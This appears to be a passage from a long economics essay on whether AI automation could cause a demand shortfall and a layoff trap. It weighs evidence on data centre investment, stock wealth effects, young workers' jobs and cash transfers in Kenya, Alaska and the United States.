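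Comparative advantage leaves some work for people to do, but it doesn't guarantee that the work pays well. Suppose an hour of AI time can produce 100 hours' worth of coding or 10 hours' worth of care. If an hour's worth of coding sells for $2, using the AI for care means giving up $200 of coding, or $20 for each hour's worth of care, so a human carer can charge up to $20 an hour. If computing becomes so plentiful that an hour's worth of coding sells for 5 cents, the carer can charge only up to 50 cents. Albrecht accepts that wages may fall in such tasks, and sees this as the adjustment that keeps people employed. In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, comparative advantage works like retraining, since the new job determines how much of the lost pay a worker recovers. The trap disappears only if the new job pays at least as well as the old one.

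The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) also made the accounting objection, and added that computing power would limit automation. If companies tried to replace most office workers at once, demand for chips and electricity would push up the price of AI until people were cheaper for some tasks.

In the model, more expensive AI reduces automation but does not remove the externality. If doing a task with AI really cost $60, firms would automate 35 tasks each, but their joint profit would be highest at 5 each. The gap would still be 30 tasks, because it depends on the lost sales and the number of firms, not on the cost of AI.

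According to Citadel Securities, AI could reduce total spending for a long time only if adoption sped up greatly, AI replaced nearly all labour, governments did nothing, investment absorbed little of the savings, and computing power grew without limit. These conditions are a serious problem for Citrini's scenario, though they may be too strict. Spending could fall enough to cause a recession without AI replacing nearly everyone, as ordinary recessions show. The layoff trap depends on much weaker assumptions, because it concludes only that competing firms earn less than they could by coordinating.

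Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, accepts that AI could wreck whole industries, as streaming wrecked video rental shops, but cannot think of a case in which such disruption caused an economic crisis. He argues that if AI raises productivity, prices fall and everyone whose job is safe can afford more. He thinks AI could cause a recession only if the losers were so deep in debt that they cut their spending by much more than the winners increased theirs, and he finds no evidence of that.

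The scenario includes such a mechanism, since it relies on professionals with large mortgages and software companies with large loans. American households owe about $13 trillion on their homes, according to the memo. Bank records would be needed to tell whether the people whose jobs AI threatens most could keep up their payments. The layoff trap model cannot show this because nobody in it has debt. It also has only one industry, so it cannot capture the effect Krugman describes, in which lower prices raise spending elsewhere.

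Pay can stagnate for a long time without a collapse in total spending. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that the investor Paul Kedrosky pointed to the "Engels' pause", the decades around 1800 when British output per person grew but wages did not. The economic historian Robert Allen, who named it, thinks the United States and Britain have been in a similar pause since the early 1970s. If so, workers could do badly for decades while the economy kept growing, because owners spent and invested enough to make up for workers' weaker spending. That would count against a spiral of automation and falling demand.

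Falk and Tsoukalas say their model would be supported by an industry in which mass layoffs came with falling profits. Cheaper production normally raises profits, so this pattern would be hard to explain without a demand externality. They acknowledge that layoffs are not yet large enough for the pattern to appear. The record share of income going to American profits is the opposite of what the trap would produce, although a trap in a few industries would be hard to see in a national figure.

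### Other reasons to automate too much

Economists have found other ways in which automation can go wrong, and most of them do not involve a shortage of customers.

In *Robots Are Us* (2015), Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff and two co-authors describe an economy in which programmers write code that helps machines produce goods. When code lasts longer, firms build up a large stock of it and eventually need fewer programmers to add more. After an initial boom, programmers' pay falls. Young people save for old age out of their wages, so they save less, and the economy ends up with fewer machines and buildings. Later generations can be poorer than those who lived before the technology improved.

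In Citrini's scenario, owners save too much of what the machines earn, whereas in the model by Benzell et al., badly paid workers save too little to replace the machines. Encouraging people to spend would therefore help in Citrini's scenario but do harm in the Benzell model. In that model, making all code free to copy, a popular idea, can also reduce the reward for writing code and leave people worse off.

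In a 2019 chapter on AI and income distribution, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz focus on whether the winners from new technology compensate the losers. Better technology lets an economy produce more, so everyone could be better off if the winners could pay the losers at no cost. But taxes discourage some useful activity and governments may not want to redistribute, so workers can lose even while total income rises. Korinek and Stiglitz also discuss why laid-off workers may stay unemployed. Employers sometimes pay more than they need to because well-paid staff work harder, so they will not hire someone who offers to work for less.

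Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi come closest to Falk and Tsoukalas's conclusion in *Inefficient Automation* (2025), but for a different reason. In their model, laid-off workers take years to move into new occupations and cannot borrow much in the meantime. Firms judge automation investments by the market interest rate. If that rate is 5 percent, $100 spent now is worthwhile when it brings in more than about $110 in two years. But a laid-off worker who has used up her savings may need the $100 now so badly that even $130 in two years would not make up for losing it. Firms do not take this into account, so they automate too fast.

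Beraja and Zorzi find that a government should tax automation to slow it down and improve efficiency, even if it does not care about inequality. The gains are large even where unemployment benefits are generous, and the tax would matter most while workers are still changing occupations. The inefficiency arises because workers cannot borrow, not because firms run short of customers, so it would remain even if a central bank replaced every dollar of lost sales.

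## Does the wealth of technology firms and their owners come back as jobs?

The layoff trap model covers the owners' money only within their own industry, but in a real economy that money also reaches other industries. Owners spend more when their shares rise, and technology firms spend their profits on buildings and machines that workers have to make. New technology can also create new kinds of work, whoever owns it.

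### Spending out of share gains

Share prices and hiring often rise together, but this doesn't show that richer shareholders create jobs. Investors bid up shares when they expect a strong economy, and employers hire for the same reason.

*Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) avoids this problem by comparing US counties. Suppose workers in each of two counties earn $1 billion a year, but residents of the first own $4 billion of shares and residents of the second own $1 billion. If the stock market rises by 10 percent, the first county gains $400 million and the second $100 million. News about the national economy reaches both counties, so if hiring rises more in the first over the next two years, the extra wealth is the likely reason.

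Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimated how much stock each county's residents owned, starting from the dividends they reported on their tax returns between 1989 and 2015. If shares pay 2 percent a year, $2 million of dividends implies $100 million of shares. They added an estimate for retirement accounts but left out traditional pension schemes. Their figures for jobs and pay come from reports that employers file for unemployment insurance, which cover about 95 percent of employment.

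When a county's shares gained value equal to 1 percent of its yearly pay, total pay was 0.0218 percent higher seven quarters later and employment was 0.0077 percent higher. The effect per 1 percent is small, but share gains can be large compared with pay. In the example, the gap between the two counties' gains is 30 percent of a year's pay, so total pay in the richer county would end up about 0.65 percent higher and employment about 0.23 percent higher.

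The extra jobs were in house building and in shops, restaurants and hotels, which sell mostly to people nearby. Farming, mining and manufacturing, which sell to the whole country, added none. This makes the result more convincing, because if wealthy counties simply did better in good times, their factories should have hired too. Shareholders may still buy manufactured goods, but the factories that make them are usually elsewhere, so a comparison between counties cannot detect those jobs.

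Chodorow-Reich and colleagues then used the extra pay in local services to estimate how much shareholders had spent. They relied on earlier research for how much local income grows when residents spend an extra dollar and for the share of income that goes to workers. They calculated that households spend about 3.2 cents more a year for each extra dollar of stock wealth.

If the central bank did not respond, a 20 percent rise in share prices, about the size of an ordinary year's swing, would raise the national wage bill by at least 1.7 percent and hours worked by at least 0.7 percent after two years. More than half of the gain in the wage bill would therefore come from higher hourly pay rather than more work.

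Suppose technology shares made their owners $10 trillion richer. If owners spent 3.2 cents a year of each extra dollar of wealth, their spending would rise by $320 billion a year, or about 1 percent of US GDP. At a more cautious 2 cents, it would rise by $200 billion, or about 0.6 percent. If workers spend 70 cents of each extra dollar they earn, as in the earlier worked example, pay rises of roughly $290 billion to $460 billion a year would add as much spending. A gain in share prices therefore supports some jobs, but few relative to the size of the gain.

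It is uncertain how many cents households spend from each extra dollar of stock wealth. In the research that Chodorow-Reich and colleagues review, an early comparison of American shareholders with other households found 5 to 15 cents, and later work with more years of data found less. Swedish records gave about 3 cents for the top 30 percent of earners, who own most of the shares, while two studies that compared American states found almost no spending. People who own a lot of stock are rarely short of cash, which may explain why they spend so little of a gain. Swedish households' spending also responded less to rising share prices than to dividends.

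The estimate of 1.7 percent also depends on the central bank not reacting. When inflation is above target, as it was in the United States in 2026, a central bank is likely to raise interest rates to offset the extra spending. Restaurants near wealthy shareholders may still hire, but higher rates make mortgages more expensive, so builders elsewhere lose work.

### What the data centres pay for

Technology firms spend much of their profit on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts capital expenditure by the five largest US technology firms at $380 billion in 2025 and cites forecasts of roughly double that for 2026. The New York Federal Reserve's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026), gives a figure of roughly $300 billion in 2025 for a different group, which includes OpenAI and Anthropic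 but not Microsoft.

A firm that spends its profits on a data centre puts money back into the economy, as the bakery's owner did when he paid builders for a second shop, but less of that money reaches American workers. Jason Furman, who was President Obama's chief economist, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that the United States is spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them. He assumes that imports make up 75 percent of the extra spending. The import share is about 90 percent for computers but only 10 percent for construction.

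Imports don't count towards GDP, so $100 of spending on a data centre that includes $75 of foreign equipment adds only $25 to American GDP. The other $75 also pays workers and shareholders, but mostly in Taiwan and other countries where firms make chips and assemble computers. By the third quarter of 2026, data centre spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, and about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment.

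Furman simulated the American economy with and without the boom, using a large model that the Federal Reserve's staff built for forecasting.

| Scenario | Effect on GDP | Effect on unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres alone, by the third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| Data centres and the rise in share prices, same date | +0.6% | −0.3 points |
| Data centres alone, spending level after 2026, by the end of 2028 | +0.45% | −0.25 points |
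| Data centres alone, spending still growing, by the end of 2028 | +0.7% | −0.35 points |

In November 2026 the United States had about 172 million people working or looking for work, so 0.3 points is about 500,000 people. Most of that effect comes from share prices rather than the data centres. In Furman's simulation, if the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which is far from a recession.

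The simulation may understate both the gains and the risk. It leaves out any productivity gains from AI, and Furman warns in *What If?* that its model tends to produce small responses and handles the financial system poorly. Its weakness on finance matters because, according to Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026), firms increasingly pay for data centres with kinds of debt that hide the risk.

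Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, also found that AI investment adds much less to American GDP after subtracting imports. They calculate that the services sold by the new data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as building them has. This extra output may not bring more jobs, since a data centre needs few people to run it.

### Does AI investment push out other investment?

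A 200-megawatt data centre campus costs about $8.2 billion and employs 50 to 150 people once it is running. Krugman (2026), in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, compares this with the rest of the economy, which has about $700,000 of fixed assets for each worker. At that rate, $8.2 billion would support nearly 12,000 jobs.

The comparison matters only if data centres replace other investment, an effect economists call crowding out. In a slump, a firm can build a data centre using idle workers and savings. Near full employment, it competes with other borrowers for limited credit, and interest rates rise until some of them drop their plans.

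Krugman (2026), in *AI Versus Everything Else*, explains why technology firms are rarely the ones to give up investments when interest rates rise. A computer chip loses its value so quickly that interest is a small part of what it costs to own. If a chip loses 25 percent of its price each year, a rise in interest rates from 5 to 6 percent increases the yearly cost of owning it from 30 to 31 percent of its price, or by about 3 percent. For an office building that loses 2 percent a year, the same rise increases the yearly cost from 7 to 8 percent, or by 14 percent.

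Krugman found no crowding out in the technology boom of the 1990s, mostly because foreign investors brought in enough money to finance it. He sees no such inflow now.

He then extends the comparison to all the data centres that firms are likely to build. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) reports a projection by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that investment in them will total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. Krugman calculates that this capital will employ about ten million fewer people than it would have elsewhere. He expects this to lower wages rather than leave ten million more people unemployed, since most of them would find other work.

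About 165 million Americans have jobs, so ten million is 6 percent of them. If all other workers ended up with 6 percent less equipment and building space, a common rule of thumb is that output per worker would be about 2 percent lower. On this rough calculation, pay would probably fall by a similar amount relative to what it would otherwise have been. That is a real loss, but it would build up over years and would not be visible in any single month's job figures.

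Lael Brainard, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, had earlier made a similar argument in *Artificial Intelligence Structural Shifts and Monetary Policy* (2025). She said that the AI industry's demand for capital raises other firms' financing costs, and that this can help explain why the economy had been growing without adding many jobs.

American investment figures partly support them. Furman reports that private investment other than data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, office and warehouse construction each fell by 13 percent after adjusting for costs, and factory construction fell by 22 percent.

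But the fall of 0.7 percent of GDP is only about half as large as the rise in data centre spending, which was 1.3 percent of GDP. So even if AI caused the whole fall, about half of the boom did not replace anything. AI probably did not cause the whole fall. Some decline was likely anyway, because many firms need less office space since their staff began working from home, and factory building had soared after Congress approved subsidies for chip plants in 2022. In Furman's simulation, data centres and AI share gains together raised the Federal Reserve's main interest rate by only about 0.35 percentage points.

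The number of jobs lost also depends on what firms and families would have built instead. Krugman's figure of $700,000 per worker comes to about $115 trillion for the whole workforce, so it seems to include houses and roads as well as business property. Higher interest rates discourage house building in particular, and houses provide no jobs once they are finished. If data centres mostly replace houses, fewer homes are built but the country loses few permanent jobs.

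Counting only on-site staff can also mislead. A power station employs few people, but thousands of firms need its electricity. Similarly, a data centre's wider effect on jobs depends on whether the AI it runs creates more work for its users or replaces them, and the number of staff on site is weak evidence of that.

The economics writer Noah Smith defended the boom's record on employment before Krugman published these two articles. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) is a reply to an earlier column in which Krugman said that AI does nothing for most people. Smith points out that construction jobs have grown since late 2022, both in number and as a share of the workforce, with the largest gains in the trades that data centres need. Construction workers' pay has also risen faster than prices since mid-2022.

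This is a fair reply to the claim that ordinary workers get nothing, but it doesn't address Krugman's later argument about the decades after the builders leave. The increase since 2022 also includes people who built the subsidised factories.

The boom also imposes costs on consumers. Demand from data centres has pushed up the price of memory chips, and Liberty Street Economics reports that these costs are now reaching consumer electronics. A family that pays more for a laptop as a result has less to spend on other things, whether or not they own technology shares.

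### Work that did not exist before

Many people have jobs because of a technology but don't work for the firm that owns it. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) includes them by looking at how tasks move between people and machines in whole industries.

If people do six of an industry's ten equally valuable tasks, workers receive 60 percent of its income. If a machine takes over one of their tasks, their share falls to 50 percent, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. If the industry then adds two new tasks that people do better than machines, people do seven of twelve tasks and their share rises to 58 percent, which is the reinstatement effect. Automation can also raise sales and create work in the remaining tasks, as in the bakery.

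Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry data on pay and output to estimate how automation and new tasks changed the demand for labour in the United States. By their estimate, automation reduced demand by about 0.5 percent a year between 1947 and 1987, and new tasks added about the same amount back. Between 1987 and 2017, automation reduced it by 0.7 percent a year and new tasks added back only about 0.35 percent. They blame slower employment growth on faster displacement of workers, especially in manufacturing, and on fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth.

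Acemoglu and Restrepo did not observe these tasks directly. They infer automation when labour's share of an industry's income falls by more than changes in wages and the cost of capital would explain. They can therefore mistake a shift of sales to superstar firms for automation.

In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) built a database of job titles that appeared over eight decades to track new kinds of work. They used the US Census Bureau's index of job titles, which the Bureau updates as people report jobs not yet on it. Later additions include "wind turbine technician" and "sommelier". Most Americans now work in specialities that did not exist in 1940.

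Between 1940 and 1980, new job titles appeared mostly in factory and office work with middling pay. Since 1980 they have appeared mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. The creation of new kinds of jobs therefore doesn't guarantee a good one for somebody whose old job has disappeared.

Autor and colleagues compared patent texts with job descriptions to find out why new work appears in some occupations and not others. If a patent resembles what an occupation produces, they treat it as an invention that helps its workers. If it resembles the tasks those workers perform, they treat it as automation. Inventions that helped workers led to new job titles and higher demand for workers, while automation slowed the appearance of new titles and lowered demand. The two kinds of invention tend to occur in the same occupations.

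Demand mattered as well as inventions. More new specialities appeared in occupations where demand for their products rose for some outside reason, such as a change in the age of the population, and fewer appeared where demand fell, for example because of competition from Chinese imports.

This is some of the most direct evidence that weak spending leads to fewer new kinds of work, but it does not show whose spending creates new work. Elderly patients with public insurance can create demand for new medical specialities, and people who dine in expensive restaurants can create demand for sommeliers. A shift of income from workers to owners would reduce new work in some occupations and increase it in others.

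*New Frontiers* also finds that the harm automation does to demand for workers has grown over the last four decades, while the benefit from inventions that help workers has not. New work also takes years to appear, and a new task helps workers only as long as people do it better or more cheaply than machines. A general-purpose AI system might learn a new task almost as soon as somebody invents it, which no earlier machine could do.

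So far, American executives mostly report using AI in ways that could create work. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed them for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that productivity gains seem to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, not from cutting costs. But most firms use AI only lightly, and executives may prefer to describe it as a source of new products rather than as a way to employ fewer people.

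### Young workers and missing office jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. They used data from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to study millions of workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, with software development and customer service near the top.

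Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022, relative to the least exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were largest where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it. They suggest that AI can replace what graduates learn from books more easily than what experienced workers learn on the job.

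They compared workers within the same firm. If a bank cuts all hiring by 10 percent because of higher interest rates, this comparison shows no effect. It shows an effect only if the bank cuts hiring of young programmers more than hiring of young cashiers.

Critics reply that interest rates can affect some jobs in a firm more than others. Software projects often pay off years later, so they are among the first things firms cancel when borrowing gets expensive. US advertisements for programming jobs were already falling in 2022, before ChatGPT came out that November. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and a tax change that took effect in 2022 made software development more expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar results after leaving out technology firms and computer occupations, which answers part of this criticism.

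Other researchers have found that AI has had little effect on work. The Budget Lab at Yale University reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States had not changed much faster since ChatGPT's release than it did when the internet arrived. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours in 11 occupations exposed to AI.

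Young people may still face a real problem despite these results. Workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, so a 13 percent fall in their number would barely change the national mix of jobs. The Danish study mostly measured what happened to people who already had jobs, not whether firms stopped hiring new workers.

In their review *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI's effects on the labour market were small and somewhat mixed. They see some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, and think that most of the change is still to come. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls claims of harm to particular groups premature. Most of the studies available to these reviews use data from before AI agents could complete long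 office tasks on their own.

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, cited in Axios' *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and AI is one possible cause, according to the report.

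The decline started too early for AI to explain all of it. In April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old, and few firms used it for serious work. The Federal Reserve had also just raised interest rates from near zero to almost 5 percent in about a year. The size of the gap also depends on assuming that white-collar employment would have kept growing at its earlier pace. AI could still explain why the jobs have not come back.

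### The payroll figures for November 2026

The newest national job figures are weak. The US lost 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics also cut its estimates of new jobs from 60,000 to 3,000 for September and from 165,000 to 144,000 for October. Job growth averaged 47,000 a month over the three months. It had averaged 67,000 a month over the year before November, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026).

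One month of data is weak evidence, because the monthly change has a margin of error of more than 100,000 jobs either way. Unemployment was also only 4.0 percent, which seems inconsistent with such weak hiring.

The likely explanation is that few people are joining the workforce. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Barr (2026) noted in February that both job creation and labour force growth had been near zero over the previous year. An extra 67,000 jobs a month would be too few to stop unemployment rising if 100,000 more people wanted work each month, but they are more than enough if the workforce barely grows. Slow job growth in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of a shortage of work than it would have been ten years earlier.

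Hourly pay rose by 3.0 percent in the year to November, less than the 4.2 percent inflation rate of last May. Unless inflation has slowed a good deal since then, the average worker's pay buys less than it did a year ago. Pressure on pay with little unemployment would fit Krugman's argument, but it could also result from an ordinary rise in prices that employers have not yet matched.

### Interest rates or AI?

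Higher interest rates and AI should have different effects on the job market. Interest rates mainly affect house building, car sales and firms that depend on loans, and hiring there should recover when rates fall. If AI were replacing people, job losses would be concentrated in occupations exposed to AI and would continue after rates fell.

Output can also help distinguish a fall in demand from replacement by AI. A call centre that loses customers handles fewer calls, while one that replaces staff with AI still handles the calls but stops hiring. A good test would therefore look for firms whose sales keep growing while they hire fewer juniors, and compare those that adopted AI early with similar firms that did not.

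The November figures look more like a general slowdown. J News Network reports that hiring was flat in every major industry, including those where AI can do little of the work. CBS News links the weak month to high interest rates and inflation. But broad industry figures could hide a fall in junior office jobs if other hiring offset it.

Neither cause is that most people have too little to spend, which is why firms stop hiring in the argument about wealth concentration. Inflation above the Federal Reserve's target in 2026 suggests too much spending rather than too little, and Furman describes an economy in which AI has added to demand.

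The two explanations also overlap, because the AI boom has raised interest rates. A carpenter who loses work because mortgages became more expensive may have lost it partly because of data centres, even though no machine can do the carpentry. Studies that compare occupations exposed to AI with unexposed ones would count that carpenter as unaffected by AI.

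## Do new markets and jobs appear when poorer people have more to spend?

If firms neglect poorer customers because they have too little money, giving those customers more should bring new products, businesses and work. The ideal test would permanently move a large amount of income from firm owners to everyone else, and then count the new markets. No country has tried that, but several programmes have tested parts of it.

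### A thousand dollars in rural Kenya

Between 2014 and 2017 the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households in western Kenya. Each payment equaled about nine months of a typical recipient's spending. At the peak, a year's payments exceeded 15 percent of the recipient villages' yearly output.

Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, ran the programme as an experiment. They randomly chose which of 653 villages got the money and varied how many of the surrounding villages got it, so that they could measure what happened to nearby people and shops that received nothing.

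Eighteen months after the first payments, recipients were spending about 13 percent more than they otherwise would have. Their neighbours who received nothing were also spending about 13 percent more, mostly because they earned more in wages. Business revenue rose by 65 percent in the villages that got the money and by 48 percent in those that did not.

Egger and colleagues estimate that each $1,000 given out raised the area's output by about $2,500 over 29 months, a multiplier of 2.5. This is the reverse of what happened in the bakery town. Recipients spent about 93 cents of each dollar, around four-fifths of it on local products, so about 76 cents became income for somebody nearby. If that person did the same, another 58 cents followed, then 44, and so on, for a total of about $3.20. The 2.5 estimate comes from surveys of what people and firms earned and spent. Its standard error is about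 1.4, so the true multiplier could easily be close to 1 or 4.

Prices rose by 0.1 percent on average, and by less than 1 percent even in the months when the most money arrived.

The money also led to few new businesses. The average village had about 100 households and 112 businesses, counting family farms. The estimated increase was one or two businesses per village, which Egger and colleagues do not treat as evidence of new firms. Existing firms also invested little more. Those in the villages that got the money spent over three-quarters more on wages, but households' total working hours didn't rise noticeably, so workers seem to have gained mostly through higher hourly pay.

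*Slack and Economic Development* (Walker, Shah and colleagues, 2024) explains how sales could grow so much without new firms or higher prices. Suppose a village mill can grind 100 sacks of grain a day and customers bring 40. The owner can't buy half a machine or hire half a worker, so the machine and the worker are idle most of the time. If customers start bringing 70 sacks, the extra 30 cost almost nothing to grind. The owner raises the price only when customers bring more than 100, and a second machine pays for itself only when the price is high enough.

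Extra demand therefore fills idle shops and mills before it opens new ones. The payments in Kenya were also a one-off, and recipients knew it, so a mill owner had little reason to buy a machine that would last ten years. The trial is good evidence that poor customers' spending raises other people's incomes, but for these two reasons it is weaker evidence about new markets.

### A dividend for every Alaskan

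Alaska makes permanent payments from wealth that its residents own in common. The state put part of its oil royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests in a wide range of assets. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident, including children, an equal yearly dividend. The dividend was $331 in 1984 and $2,072 in 2015, and the average household has received about $3,900 a year.

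Everybody in Alaska gets the dividend, so there is no comparison group inside the state. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compares Alaska with a weighted mix of other states, including Utah, Wyoming and Washington. Jones and Marinescu chose the weights so that the mix closely matched Alaska's employment rate and workforce in the five years before the dividend began.

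From 1982 to 2014, the share of Alaskans with a job was 0.1 percentage points higher than in the mix of other states used for comparison, practically no difference. The share working part time was 1.8 points higher, an increase of 17 percent. Some full-time workers may have cut their hours, or some people who would otherwise not have worked may have taken part-time jobs. Part-time work increased most among married women.

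People usually work a little less when they receive unearned money. Using a study of lottery winners, Jones and Marinescu calculate that Alaska's dividend should have lowered the share of people with jobs by 1.7 points. They think the share didn't fall because Alaskans spent the money locally, which created jobs. They assume that residents spend half of the dividend and that 69 percent of this spending stays in the state. Research on public spending suggests that $100,000 of spending supports about 1.9 jobs, so an average dividend of $1,495 per person would add about one job for every 100 people. Together, the two effects imply a fall of 0.7 points, which is close to their finding that the share didn't fall.

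This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The margin of error on the employment result runs from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 3.3, so the lottery prediction, which assumes no extra jobs from spending, fits the data almost as well. Jones and Marinescu don't test the explanation directly, but they find that employment held up better in industries that sell to local people, as it should have if residents' spending was creating jobs. Employment fell by 4.8 points in industries that compete with the rest of the world and was unchanged in local ones. However, the comparison states in that check matched Alaska very poorly even before 1982.

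The Alaska results therefore do not suggest that a modest, permanent payment to everyone greatly reduces employment. They provide little evidence about new markets, because Jones and Marinescu measured jobs and hours, not firms or products.

### The American start-up boom of 2020

The US government sent much larger sums to households during the pandemic, including $1,200 per adult from April 2020 and $600 from the end of December. Fazio, Guzman and colleagues (2021), in *How is COVID Changing the Geography of Entrepreneurship?*, counted new business registrations in eight states over this period.

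Business registrations fell in March 2020 to 57 percent of their level a year earlier. They began to recover around the time Congress passed the first relief package, and the total for the year was 21 percent above 2019. Registrations had been flat for weeks when Congress passed the second package in December, and they rose by about 8 percent within two weeks. Most of the new businesses were small partnerships and limited companies. Registrations in the legal form that start-ups usually choose when they want outside investors stayed close to their 2019 level.

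Business registrations in low-income areas changed by no more than 5 percent, both when the pandemic began and after the first payments. In high-income areas they fell by over half and then rose to more than 20 percent above their 2019 level. The strongest growth was in well-off neighbourhoods with many Black residents, where registrations were 50 percent higher than in 2019 within 12 weeks of the first package. If the payments worked by giving poorer people more to spend, one might instead expect the most new businesses in poorer neighbourhoods, where $1,200 adds proportionally more to income.

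A founder's customers may not live near the founder's address, so this doesn't rule out an effect of demand. The payments may also have helped as start-up money, especially for people whom banks had been reluctant to lend to. Fazio and colleagues suggest that both could have happened, but say their analysis does not establish cause.

The increase in registrations has other possible explanations. Shopping had moved online, people who had lost their jobs were setting up on their own, and some founders who had postponed registering in March 2020 probably registered that summer. Applications for business tax numbers were still far above their 2019 level in 2025, long after the last payment, so something more lasting must explain much of the increase. The registration data end in February 2021, the month before the largest payments, of $1,400 per person, went out.

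### Drugs for people with new insurance

The clearest case of new buying power leading to new products comes from medicine. In 2006 the US government began subsidising prescription drug insurance for older people through Medicare Part D. This was bound to raise demand much more for drugs that older people use a lot, such as dementia treatments, than for others, such as contraceptives. Margaret Blume-Kohout and Neeraj Sood (2013) used this difference to test whether drug companies changed their research.

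According to results quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist, by 2006–2007 the number of drugs entering the first stage of human trials was about 34 percent higher in the average drug class than earlier trends predicted. By 2008–2010 it was just over 50 percent higher, or two to three extra drugs per class.

Most drugs that enter human trials never reach patients, so counting drugs in trials measures attempts rather than new products. Blume-Kohout and Sood also found an increase in approvals from 2008, which implies that a 10 percent larger market leads to about 28 percent more new drugs. Other research on how innovation responds to expected revenue mostly suggests 2.5 to 15 percent for the same increase, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

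The new research was not especially original either. *Pharmaceutical Profits and the Social Value of Innovation*, which examines biotechnology companies, found that Part D led to more work on older people's illnesses, mostly those that already had several treatments. It found no increase in drugs for rare diseases or in drugs that regulators had fast-tracked because patients needed them urgently. The larger market attracted competitors, as growing demand did in the supermarkets Jaravel studied, but it produced few entirely new kinds of treatment.

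Older Americans are not especially poor, and Part D gave them insurance rather than cash. The expansion of Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, fits the argument better. Most states began expanding it in 2014 or later. Poorer people got more medicine, but economists who looked for an increase in clinical trials after the expansion found none. A likely reason is that drug companies must give Medicaid large discounts, so each new patient is worth less to them, giving them little more reason to develop new drugs.

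### Fewer hours and higher prices

The largest careful trial of unconditional cash in the United States gives only modest support to the idea that poorer people start businesses when they have more money. OpenResearch, a non-profit partly funded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020, and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month.

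The recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in work. Their income excluding the payments was about $1,500 a year lower, but they received $11,400 a year more in payments than the comparison group, so they were still much better off. They were more likely to have an idea for a business and more interested in starting one, but as a group they were not significantly more likely to have started one. OpenResearch found more business starts among Black recipients by the third year, which resembles the neighbourhood pattern in 2020, but results for one part of a sample are more likely to arise by chance.

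The trial measures how people respond to having more money. It can't show whether their spending creates jobs for others, because 1,000 people spread over two states are too few to change any shop's sales. In Kenya, people who had received nothing accounted for more than four-fifths of the households' contribution to the multiplier, so Egger and colleagues would have missed most of the effect if they had studied only recipients.

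When many people get money and sellers cannot supply more, prices rise instead. Egger and colleagues cite a programme in the Philippines in which cash transfers raised the prices of protein-rich foods by 5 to 7 percent. The same problem occurred on a much larger scale in the United States in 2021, when consumer prices rose by 7 percent. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimated that government support to households and firms may have added about 3 percentage points to inflation by the end of that year.

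Used cars show why the money did not simply bring more goods. Carmakers had plenty of willing buyers but too few computer chips to build enough new cars, so people bid up the price of used ones by about 37 percent during 2021. For many months, the extra demand mostly moved money from buyers to sellers.

Shortages can still lead firms to add capacity if they expect the demand to last, because higher prices make a new factory more profitable. But a factory takes years to build, so household payments that end after a few months give firms little reason to start one.

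### From a village to a rich economy

The largest difference between the Kenyan villages and a country like the United States is where the money comes from. GiveDirectly's donors live elsewhere, so their gifts didn't reduce anyone's spending in the villages. If a government taxes the owners of technology firms and gives the money to everyone else, the owners spend and invest less.

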